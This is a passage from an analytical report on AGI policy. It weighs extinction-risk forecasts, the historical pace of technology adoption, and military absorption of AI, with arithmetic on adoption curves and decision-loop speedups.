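Extinction estimates create a different problem, because many are below 1% and the directive has no term for probabilities that low. The best-known set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They gave probabilities, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds, and could earn money for doing so. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for all causes combined, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives those for AI. Catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity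 within five years.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Under the directive, the specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction by AI counts as "remote". The directive has no term for the superforecasters' 0.38%, and neither does Kent's chart, whose lowest band goes no lower than 2%. An analyst who stretched "remote" to cover 0.38% would use the same word for two estimates that differ by a factor of eight. This gap in the scales is harmless for most intelligence questions, because nobody has the evidence to tell one chance in 200 from one in 2,000, and either can usually be ignored. Such differences matter for extinction, because in a world of eight billion people, a 0.38% chance that everyone dies amounts to about thirty million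 expected deaths.

The superforecasters' estimate was low partly because they doubted that AGI would arrive. When asked to suppose that AGI or something similarly transformative appeared by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate, which moves it above 1.5% and back into the table as "remote". Even then, they thought humanity would very probably survive. They also thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI several times as likely to cause extinction. Their forecasts therefore support Vermeer's feeling that nuclear war is the more tangible danger when the outcome is catastrophe, but not when it is extinction.

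### Objections to putting a number on extinction

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but there is no such record of civilizations that built superintelligence. Forecasters have to pick an analogy, such as the extinction of other species or the history of dangerous inventions, and their choice largely determines the forecast. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

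Forecasters also improve by finding out when they were wrong. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years. Forecasters won't learn the result of a forecast about 2100 in time to improve, and nobody will be left to score it if humanity goes extinct. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

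The participants' behavior gives this objection some force. They argued for four months, and neither side changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues note that this would be puzzling if people had been methodically sifting evidence. It makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where they would not risk an embarrassing correction for a long time. The people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits that explanation.

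The forecasts depend heavily on who is asked. About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on extinction risk. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction risk. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that part of each answer reflects a person's general outlook.

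The wording of the question can matter even more. The institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. When it showed members of the same sample examples of rare events and asked for odds instead of percentages, the median fell to about one in 15 million. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, one of its employees guessed that specialists and superforecasters would be less easily swayed. A critic replied that the effect would still be enormous even if they were far less easily swayed. The second decimal place in 0.38% is therefore probably not meaningful.

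### Checking the forecasters against events

Some of the tournament's questions were about the near future, so researchers can check how accurate the same forecasters were. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned progress in AI: three benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the specialists had assigned those outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the figures were 25% and 7.2%.

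The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-run risks, so these results give little reason to conclude that the superforecasters are too complacent about AI or that their 0.38% should go up. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated how fast green hydrogen would get cheaper and how fast carbon capture would grow. Individual forecasters in either group failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change.

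The check does undermine the argument that the superforecasters' number for AI deserves extra weight because of their record, since their record on AI was the worse of the two. But four outcomes is a small sample, and other evidence is more favorable to forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that a different group's median forecasts were mostly close, although they underestimated one cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points. Longer-range forecasts have been less accurate. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026.

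The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have been badly wrong about something they said would make extinction several times more likely.

### Why an agency might give one anyway

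Intelligence agencies already make judgments about things that have never happened. Kent describes an officer who reports a new airfield, says it is almost certainly military, and adds that the country will probably lengthen the runways. The country's leaders may not have decided about the runways, so the officer is estimating something nobody can know. Kent thought such statements were common in intelligence work. National security practitioners also gave numbers for AGI in a 2026 survey. Such judgments are easier to support for AGI than for extinction, though. Governments have lengthened many runways, and AI progress has been measured, but analysts have no past cases or measurements to use for human extinction.

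A second reply is that agencies don't only estimate how likely events are. They also warn of possible events that would be bad enough to prepare for, and describe what the first signs would be. Kent wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", with no adjective attached, for important matters whose odds they could not judge, hoping it would prompt readers to make contingency plans. An analyst could therefore write that it is possible AI will cause human extinction and list the indicators, without giving a number. RAND took a related approach when it asked whether extinction by AI was feasible rather than how probable it was.

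Calling an outcome "possible" without saying how likely it is doesn't help an official decide how much to spend, and Kent warned that readers grow numb to the word if analysts use it for trivial things. When planners insisted on figures that nobody could properly estimate, Kent's office sometimes gave them ranges and called these "intelligence assumptions for planning". One set of tables, on how a foreign country might divide its nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist, carried a warning in red across the figures in case someone separated them from the caveats. Extinction estimates that circulate in Washington as a single percentage could use a similar warning.

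The third reply is that declining to give a number only hides the judgment. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, notes that policymakers have to make assumptions about how likely events are, and describes helping them do so as a critical function of intelligence. An official who funds pandemic defenses but not work on keeping AI under control has compared the two risks, whether or not anyone wrote the comparison down. If analysts give no estimate, the official will use a guess that nobody has examined.

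This is a good argument for giving a rough range, but not for giving a figure to a decimal place. An analyst could report that the tournament's two groups gave medians of roughly 0.4% and 3%, describe who they were, and state low confidence in both. An official would learn that informed people put the risk between one in several hundred and one in thirty or so, and that the evidence cannot narrow it much further. That may be enough to decide whether to fund some precautions.

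### The skeptics under the same rules

Lindsay complains that forecasts like *AI 2027* create an "illusion of precision", yet his own near-zero estimate for the years to 2041 is more precise than those forecasts. He likens the chance of AGI to the chance that the planet will spontaneously turn into a giant baby. Even the directive's lowest term, "almost no chance", would overstate a probability that low. To justify such an estimate, an analyst would have to rule out nearly every way the forecast could fail over sixteen years, which takes much stronger evidence than calling AGI unlikely.

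Lindsay follows some of the rules. He defines AGI, gives dates, admits that his opinion is unpopular, and asks what AGI's promoters stand to gain, as an agency would ask about a source's motives. But his argument assumes that a machine cannot exceed human thinking in every area unless it can care about things and make commitments. He does not explain how his estimate would change if this assumption were wrong, and he offers no indicators.

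People who warn of AI extinction break the rules too. The Center for AI Safety's statement contains no probability to grade, and Yudkowsky and Soares's flat prediction that everyone will die allows for no alternative.

Even careful writers can run into Kent's problem. Tadepalli responds to the 35–65% forecast with "I don't think this is likely." Under the directive, "likely" starts at 55%, so someone who put the chance at 40% could write the same sentence even though 40% is within the forecast range.

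## Why invention is not adoption

Even if the November forecast is right, and before 2028 some company has AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, many security skeptics would still doubt that the world was about to change suddenly or that the company's home country had gained a lasting advantage. Drawing on economic history, they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, one with many uses that pays off only after factories, offices and laws change around it. Those changes take decades, and in the meantime the know-how spreads to other companies and countries.

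This argument assumes no limit on how capable machines can become, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 do not weaken it. It applies most directly to the decisiveness claim. It also makes the imminence claim less important, because AGI could arrive on schedule and still take a generation to have much effect.

### Forty years from the power station to the factory

The standard example comes from Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. In 1990 economists were puzzled that companies had bought so many computers with so little gain in productivity. David's paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" compared this with electricity, which had once looked just as disappointing. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet at the turn of the century only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Motors did not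 supply more than half of that power until the early 1920s.

An article on History News Network attributes the delay to the design of steam-powered factories. One huge engine drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the floors around the engine and arranged the work to suit the belts. Replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor left these constraints in place. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners spread the factory over a single floor and put the machines in the order of the work. That usually required a new building, and few owners would knock down a factory that still made money.

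Productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated sharply after the First World War. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute this to a new kind of factory designed around the electric motor, which saved capital as well as labor. A technology that spreads slowly can still have sudden effects. Electrification did little for factory productivity for almost forty years, then raised it a great deal in about ten.

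Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, extended the idea to rivalry between states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks a country's rise depends more on spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than on dominating the newest industry, which is the usual explanation. How widely the technology spreads depends on how many ordinary engineers the country trains. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine tools and mechanical engineering across its manufacturing. In the 1980s, Japan seemed to be ahead in electronics, but the United States gained more from computers because its universities produced far more people who knew how to use them.

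Ding's theory rests on three industrial revolutions, which is a small sample. In all three, people had to learn the new technology from other people. An AI model can teach its own users, and nobody knows how much that speeds up adoption.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages

The best-known application of this history to AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They predict that AI will transform the economy and society, but over decades. By "normal" they mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, as they have of other powerful tools. The word is misleading because they also apply it to technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet.

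They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. A review on Jotwell, where law professors discuss one another's work, illustrates most of them with legal research. A company trains a better language model (invention). Someone builds a research tool with it (innovation). Law firms then have to buy the tool, and lawyers have to learn when to trust it (early adoption). Finally, institutions change (adaptation). A firm that bills by the hour, for instance, has to find another way to charge for work that now takes minutes.

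Different things limit the speed of each stage. Narayanan argued in slides for a 2025 World Bank conference that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so its improvement depends on how much people let it do. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. Users are also slow to adopt new tools. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that hardly anyone used OpenAI's "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Institutions can be even slower. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

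On this view, AGI is a poor thing to plan around because nothing in particular has to happen on the day a model crosses the threshold. Treating it as a milestone is "seductive but misguided", in a line that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) highlighted.

Narayanan and Kapoor are unusually clear that only evidence about adoption and its effects bears on their thesis. When GPT-5 disappointed people and interest in their essay surged, they told readers not to treat a weak model as support for the thesis or a breakthrough as evidence against it. That position is consistent, but it makes the thesis slow to test. When asked about 2027, they said it would look much like 2025.

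Some of their secondary claims are easier to check, and a few look doubtful. In the guide they wrote that AI was nowhere close to improving itself, which is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that AI now accounts for most of Anthropic's recent speedup. They had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. In a comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters led the best bots by 20 points per question in spring 2025. By summer 2026 that lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The tie does not refute the prediction, but the trend is against it.

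Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that neither point is central. They do not expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, because most obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the systems, where better design cannot remove them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes a different part of their argument. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, as the electric motor's were, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

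### Horowitz and Kahn against the dash for AGI

Horowitz and Kahn brought the diffusion argument to foreign policy readers in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025. Events in August had helped their case. The day before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a picture of the Death Star. The model looked to Horowitz and Kahn like an ordinary improvement, and by the end of the month Altman was calling AGI "not a useful concept".

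Security analysts who doubt that AGI is imminent also dispute the claim that inventing it first would be decisive. They compare this view of AI development to a race with a finish line, where the winner takes every prize.

Skeptical analysts cite the histories of electricity and the car as evidence that inventing a technology guarantees neither its quick adoption nor control of its market. Benjamin Franklin showed that lightning was electricity in 1752, Alessandro Volta built a battery in 1799, and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, yet most homes did not get electricity for many more years. No inventor or country captured the market or stopped others from adding to the technology. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company that succeeded through better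 production rather than better engines.

The engine is the more useful case because a latecomer profited from it more than the inventor's country did. The electricity case depends on the starting date. Electricity took a century and a half to reach ordinary homes after Franklin's kite experiment, but about forty years to become dominant in factories after the first power stations opened. Someone could likewise make AI look slow by counting from the 1950s, when researchers built the first neural networks, or fast by counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022.

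Horowitz and Kahn conclude from these cases that competition over AI will probably last a generation, and that the United States should worry more about using the technology. They think China has understood this. It is putting robots to work faster, and its AI Plus initiative aims for widespread adoption in particular industries by 2027 and for AI to be part of the country's basic infrastructure by 2030. A newsletter essay, *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, gives the targets as 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China is also investing in AGI, but it puts more emphasis on applications.

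American companies have trouble getting AI out of the trial stage. Horowitz and Kahn cite estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver and that 88% of pilots never reach production, along with a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that companies will scrap 40% of their "agentic" projects by 2027. These figures show that adoption is hard, but they don't measure its speed. If companies start enough pilots, change could be rapid even if 88% of the pilots fail.

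Horowitz and Kahn want the government to become a good customer for AI. It would train its employees to use AI without trusting it too much, and fix the old computers and scattered records that make AI hard to use. Working systems inside large bureaucracies would show private companies how to adopt AI and give developers a market for practical tools. They also want a national computing resource for university researchers. They object to pursuing AGI at the expense of adoption and write, "Racing toward a myth is not sound policy." But they do not ask officials to stop thinking about AGI, and they note that research funding and new power plants would bring it closer anyway.

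Skeptical security analysts criticized AI for technical shortcomings, such as shallow reasoning, but those criticisms are now largely outdated. Their argument about adoption still holds, because even a government that expects AGI soon needs staff who can use it and computers that can run it.

It is harder to say whether China is ahead in adoption. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead, with AI deployed in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding argued in 2023 that China was much weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them, and that Western analysts overrated it as a result. In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, Adam Segal warns that diffusion might matter more than invention in 2026 but is harder to measure. The American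 view that China leads rests largely on striking examples.

Other analysts reject the idea that the AI race has a finish line, but don't share the doubts about AGI. The Lowy Institute quotes the China analyst Dan Wang, who says he is a skeptic "only of the decisive strategic advantage" and wants the country to build power plants, revive manufacturing and help companies use AI. In May 2026 the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argued in Lawfare that being ahead in AI brings marginal benefits, which are worth having but don't justify exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis applied to other technologies.

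### The "singularity delusion"

Mallaby and Elbaum published *The AI Trilemma* in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026. The trilemma is that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation going, and each goal makes the others harder to achieve. A strict licensing system would reassure voters, for example, but might slow American companies.

The "singularity delusion" reduces the first of these goals to a dash for AGI, a belief that Mallaby thinks is particularly strong at Anthropic.

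Defenders of the imminent AGI view answer the diffusion argument by saying that a sufficiently intelligent model would work out for itself how a company or an army should use it. Mallaby doesn't believe this, because the obstacles he has in mind, such as office politics and liability, can't be solved by intelligence alone. Even a brilliant plan for adoption would need the agreement of the people involved, who may include customers whose data a company wants to feed into a model.

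He had seen the alternative in China that March. Huawei is behind the frontier, but it makes its own chips, designs its own models and fits them to particular industries. Cameras and robots now inspect and service the Shanghai–Beijing bullet trains, a job mechanics used to do by crawling underneath. Hikvision, a maker of cameras and sensors, sells equipment that measures river pollution instantly, which lets a downstream city pay an upstream city to keep the water clean. Neither use requires anything close to AGI. The river sensors also illustrate complementary change, since they were useful only because somebody had designed a market around them.

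Mallaby applies the same reasoning to jobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI would disrupt half of entry-level jobs within five years. Mallaby asked two economists, Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs and Natasha Sarin of Yale, where unemployment would be in three years, and both said around 4.5%. So far the economists look closer to right. HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled. According to Fortune, Goldman counts 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI. By comparison, American employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month.

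### The arithmetic of adoption

Economists often describe adoption with an S-shaped curve. Few people take up a technology at first, then many do, and then the last holdouts trickle in. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which the share of adopters at time *t* is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here *m* is the year in which adoption reaches 50%, and *k* sets the speed. Each year the ratio of adopters to holdouts grows by a factor of e^k. Going from 10% to 90% adoption raises that ratio 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so the increase takes about 4.4/k years, or about 29 years if k is 0.15 and 7 years if k is 0.6.

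Both sides of the argument can accept this curve. They disagree about k, and the historical and recent figures imply very different values:

| What is spreading | From | To | Implied k | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | 5% in 1899 | 50% in the early 1920s | about 0.14 | just over 30 |
| Weekly ChatGPT use among people online | 13% in October 2025 | 20% in September 2026 | about 0.5 | about 9 |
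| AI adoption under China's AI Plus targets | 70% in 2027 | 90% in 2030 | 0.45 | about 10 |

These figures are rough. The ChatGPT row assumes that about six billion people are online and that all of them might eventually use it. The Chinese row describes what the government hopes will happen.

The value of k also affects how far an early start puts a country ahead. Mallaby puts China eight months behind the American frontier, and McGuire and colleagues give a lead of seven months. At the steepest point of the curve, adoption rises by k/4 a year. If both countries adopt at the same speed and one starts eight months earlier, its lead never exceeds 2.5 percentage points when k is 0.15, but can reach 10 points when k is 0.6. Even then, a rival that adopted somewhat faster could soon catch up. A short lead in invention becomes a lasting lead in adoption only if something stops the follower from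 copying, or if the leader gains something large before adoption has really begun.

### What people had adopted by 2026

User numbers are evidence for a high k. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 800 million a year earlier. Alphabet then reported more than a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app. Many people use both, but more than a billion people certainly use AI, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. AI reached people through phones and computers they already owned, whereas electricity needed wires in every street.

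Falling prices also help adoption. Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Companies' bills can still rise, because they want the newest models and use them more. Mallaby noticed in June that business leaders who had told staff to experiment freely were starting to ask what they had got for the money. Some had begun sending simple questions to cheap models and saving the expensive ones for hard problems. He thought this might hurt the companies that build data centers, but it is also part of learning to use a technology.

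The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much it has changed work. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but people used it in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. From this he derived a gain in labor productivity of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. The gain is a quarter of the share of hours, so the calculation apparently assumes that AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive. The numbers date from 2025 or earlier and are surely too low now, but they still illustrate the difference between how many people use a technology and how much they use it.

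Adoption should be fastest in software, since programmers like new tools and AI is good at their work. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the findings in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

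Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the company releases software about 1.3 times as fast, a gain of 30%. If AI made coding instantaneous, the gain would still be only 56%. The real proportions are unknown, but a slow step limits the gain in any process, which is why better models alone may add little.

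Careless code is a less likely explanation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, but the share the company later had to undo did not rise.

Skeptics can fairly see the gap between 180% and 30% as a repeat of the dynamo story, with programmers using a new tool in companies still organized the old way. But a 30% increase in releases is large for such a young technology, and AI might also take over the remaining steps, which are mostly reading, judging and writing. A software company can reorganize its work in a few months if its managers want to, without having to wait for new buildings as factory owners did.

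Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this in *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to be slow to integrate weak models, because these need special tools and procedures. He therefore predicted that companies would still be integrating them when a "drop-in remote worker" arrived, an AI that could join a company like a new employee, with an account and a manager. Companies already know how to use employees, so economic value could rise abruptly. Mallaby's questions about liability and customers' data would apply to such a worker too, but companies would have much less to redesign.

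### Effects that need few adopters

Diffusion theory explains how a technology makes a whole economy more productive, but it explains much less about harm or about advantages that a small group can take for itself. Unlike a company, which needs willing customers to profit from AI, a hacker doesn't need the victim to adopt anything.

Anthropic's Mythos model showed the difference between invention and adoption in April 2026. The Trump administration treated it as a security emergency when hardly any business had put it to use. By Mallaby's account, the administration had favored a hands-off policy but suddenly realized that the model could carry out cyberattacks that threatened everything on the internet, notably the financial system. With no regulator to turn to, officials improvised. For a long time almost nobody could use Mythos. Then the government allowed a wider release, reversed itself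 and told Anthropic not to supply the model to non-Americans, and Anthropic shut it off for everyone. The orders did not cover a comparable model from OpenAI.

Mallaby was describing what attackers could do with Mythos, but attackers had already used weaker models. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored hacking operation had used AI agents for 80–90% of the work, as Duffy notes in the collection by McGuire and colleagues. In Mexico, attackers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to steal data until the companies cut off their access. The companies could do that because the models ran on their own servers, but nobody can switch off an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

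Slow diffusion makes this problem worse. One team of attackers can use a new model the day they get it, while thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies have to find the money and people to defend themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly warns against slowing down defenses while adversaries speed up their attacks. The skeptics' best answer is that some defenses can spread quickly. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, the repair reaches hundreds of millions of machines automatically, although this protects laptops better than it protects the old control system of a dam.

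The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 show even more clearly that invention can occur without adoption. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models that had no customers. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was real and concerned algorithms now in use, The Record reported. According to Bloomingbit's account of the Financial Times' reporting, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but the price of Bitcoin still fell sharply.

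Five days earlier, Anthropic had published separate results on lattice cryptography, which many of the new standards rely on. An internal Claude model had found a faster attack on certain lattice problems, but the attack would need a quantum computer to run. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, judged that the attack does not break the main new standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised everyone to keep moving to those standards.

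A few researchers using a model found these weaknesses, but the repair has to spread through many organizations, as any new technology does. Banks, phone makers and government departments have to find the old algorithms in their systems and replace them. In 2022, a White House memorandum set 2035 as the target for most of that work. On December 2, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. The agency later reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause this research. Both companies now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

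A state that kept such a discovery secret could read its rivals' messages without any wider adoption of AI, but it would still need an organization to make use of them. Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking center, had about 9,000 staff by early 1945, most of them there to handle the volume of messages and turn them into intelligence commanders could act on. AI could do much of that work now, so the organization might be far smaller.

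For the decisiveness claim, the most important case is a laboratory using AI to improve AI. Laboratories can adopt AI more easily than almost anyone else because their staff are experts, their managers are eager, and no customer has to agree. McGuire cites the creator of Claude Code, who said that Claude wrote all of his updates to it in December 2025. By August 2026, models were doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. Adoption there took months, so the dynamo's slow spread is little reason to expect a delay inside laboratories.

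Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Some obstacles to deployment are shortages of skilled labor, such as programmers who could connect a hospital's old databases to a new system, and very capable AI would reduce these shortages directly. Other obstacles are the need for a regulator's approval or a union's consent, which depend on how badly people want the result. In 2020, drug companies and governments took Covid-19 vaccines from a published virus genome to emergency authorization in under a year, when a new vaccine normally took many years. They did this by running the steps in parallel and paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments that thought they were losing a race to superintelligence might speed up the deployment of AI in the same way.

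## How armed forces take up new technology

Military absorption is the spread of a technology through armed forces, including the changes in doctrine, training and organization it requires. In peacetime it can be even slower than the spread of a technology through an economy, because an army can go decades without discovering that it has prepared for the wrong war, while a company that adapts badly loses customers and may close. This slowness is one reason many security skeptics doubt that the country with the best AI would soon have the best military.

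### Money and reorganization

Horowitz developed his adoption-capacity theory, the subject of his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, long before he wrote about AGI. In this theory, two things determine who adopts a military innovation and how fast it spreads. One is how much money it takes, which depends mainly on the price of each ship, aircraft or weapon. The other is how much an armed force has to change its training, careers and idea of its main job.

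In a 2010 interview, CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A*, Horowitz said that expensive innovations help countries that are already rich and powerful. Innovations that require reorganization can hurt those countries, he explained, because the routines that made them good at the old way of fighting hold them back.

Aircraft carriers require a lot of both. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and mostly wanted planes to spot targets for them. Horowitz (2018) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could be a floating airfield with its own striking power.

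Even navies that understood carrier warfare found it hard to copy. A crew has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China was only starting to become competent after twenty years of work. According to Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, far more countries countered carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles than tried to adopt carriers themselves.

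The theory has weak points. *Book Review*, a critique on the site of the Yale Review of International Studies, objects that Horowitz never properly defines an organization's capacity to change, which makes it tempting to infer a military's capacity from its success. It also points out that North Korea, though one of the world's poorest countries, built nuclear weapons because it wanted them badly enough. Other scholars, writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, reworked Horowitz's statistics on 233 terrorist groups and found that the corrected results no longer supported the theory's account of which groups adopt suicide bombing. These scholars still think organization matters, and found in separate work that it limits the spread of drone warfare.

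Under the theory, some uses of AI should be easier for armed forces to adopt than others. Training a leading model is very expensive, but others can rent or copy the finished software, so cost need not prevent most armed forces from using it. The amount of reorganization required varies greatly by use. Horowitz contrasts Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze drone video, with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Maven threatened nobody's status, but the X-47B might have made pilots less important. The military did not fund the X-47B, and Horowitz attributes this to bureaucratic resistance.

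This weakens the claim that AGI would be decisive, but it offers Americans little reassurance. A country could build AGI first and then use it to improve a way of fighting that was about to become obsolete, as Britain did with its first carriers. Horowitz called this the main risk for the United States. He also thought the advantage of being first would be smaller if military AI came mostly from commercial technology, which spreads quickly, and larger if the best systems depended on military research or on computing power few could afford.

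### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

Lindsay's argument about military AI starts from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into parts and ask which parts AI makes easier. One part is prediction, which means filling in missing information from available data, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Another is judgment, which means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as whether destroying the tank justifies endangering a family nearby.

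Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Lindsay expect AI to increase demand for whatever is used alongside prediction, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. If a headquarters can suddenly get a thousand predictions a day, it needs good data for the system and people who can decide what to do about the results.

Officers often describe decisions as an OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Observing gathers data, orienting uses prediction to turn the data into a picture of the situation, deciding applies judgment, and acting changes the world and produces new data. Industrial machines automated much of the acting, and digital sensors later automated much of the observing. AI is now automating the orienting.

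Earlier rounds of automation moved human work around the loop more than they eliminated it. Guided weapons let a small force hit what had once taken fleets of bombers, for example, but choosing the targets precisely required more complex command. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect the usefulness of AI to vary by task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
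| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay think fighting tends to produce poor data and difficult judgments. An enemy also has good reason to make both worse, by poisoning data, inventing tactics that no system has seen, or hiding among civilians so that each strike becomes a moral and political problem. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), concludes that AI will make people more important in war.

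Part of this is true by definition, because somebody has to decide what a system is for, however capable it becomes. But that may leave people little to do from minute to minute. Once a commander has said what matters, working out which bridge to destroy is mostly prediction, and much of what staff officers call judgment may be prediction too. The argument holds only if goals keep changing during a war in ways that nobody could write down beforehand, which is often the case in politics but less often in missile defense.

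In Georgia Tech's account of the research, Lindsay asked whether some parts of judgment can never be automated, and left the question open. By November 2025, he was calling technology's inability to automate the full loop "the core problem."

### What happens to the last 20%

Suppose a headquarters takes ten hours to go around the loop, and AI can do eight of those hours' work 100 times faster. Those eight hours shrink to about five minutes, but the people still need their two hours. The whole cycle now takes two hours and five minutes, so it runs about 4.8 times faster:

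speedup = 1 / (0.8/100 + 0.2) ≈ 4.8

A better model would add little speed. If AI did its share 1,000 times faster, the speedup would rise only to 4.98, and it could never exceed 5. Two armies that both kept people in charge of the last 20% would therefore move at almost the same speed even if one had far better AI, though the better AI might still make more accurate predictions.

That changes if commanders start handing over the rest, assuming AI does it 100 times faster too:

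| Share of the old cycle that people keep | Speed of the whole cycle |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 times faster |
| 10% | 9.2 times faster |
| 5% | 17 times faster |
| 1% | 50 times faster |
| None | 100 times faster |

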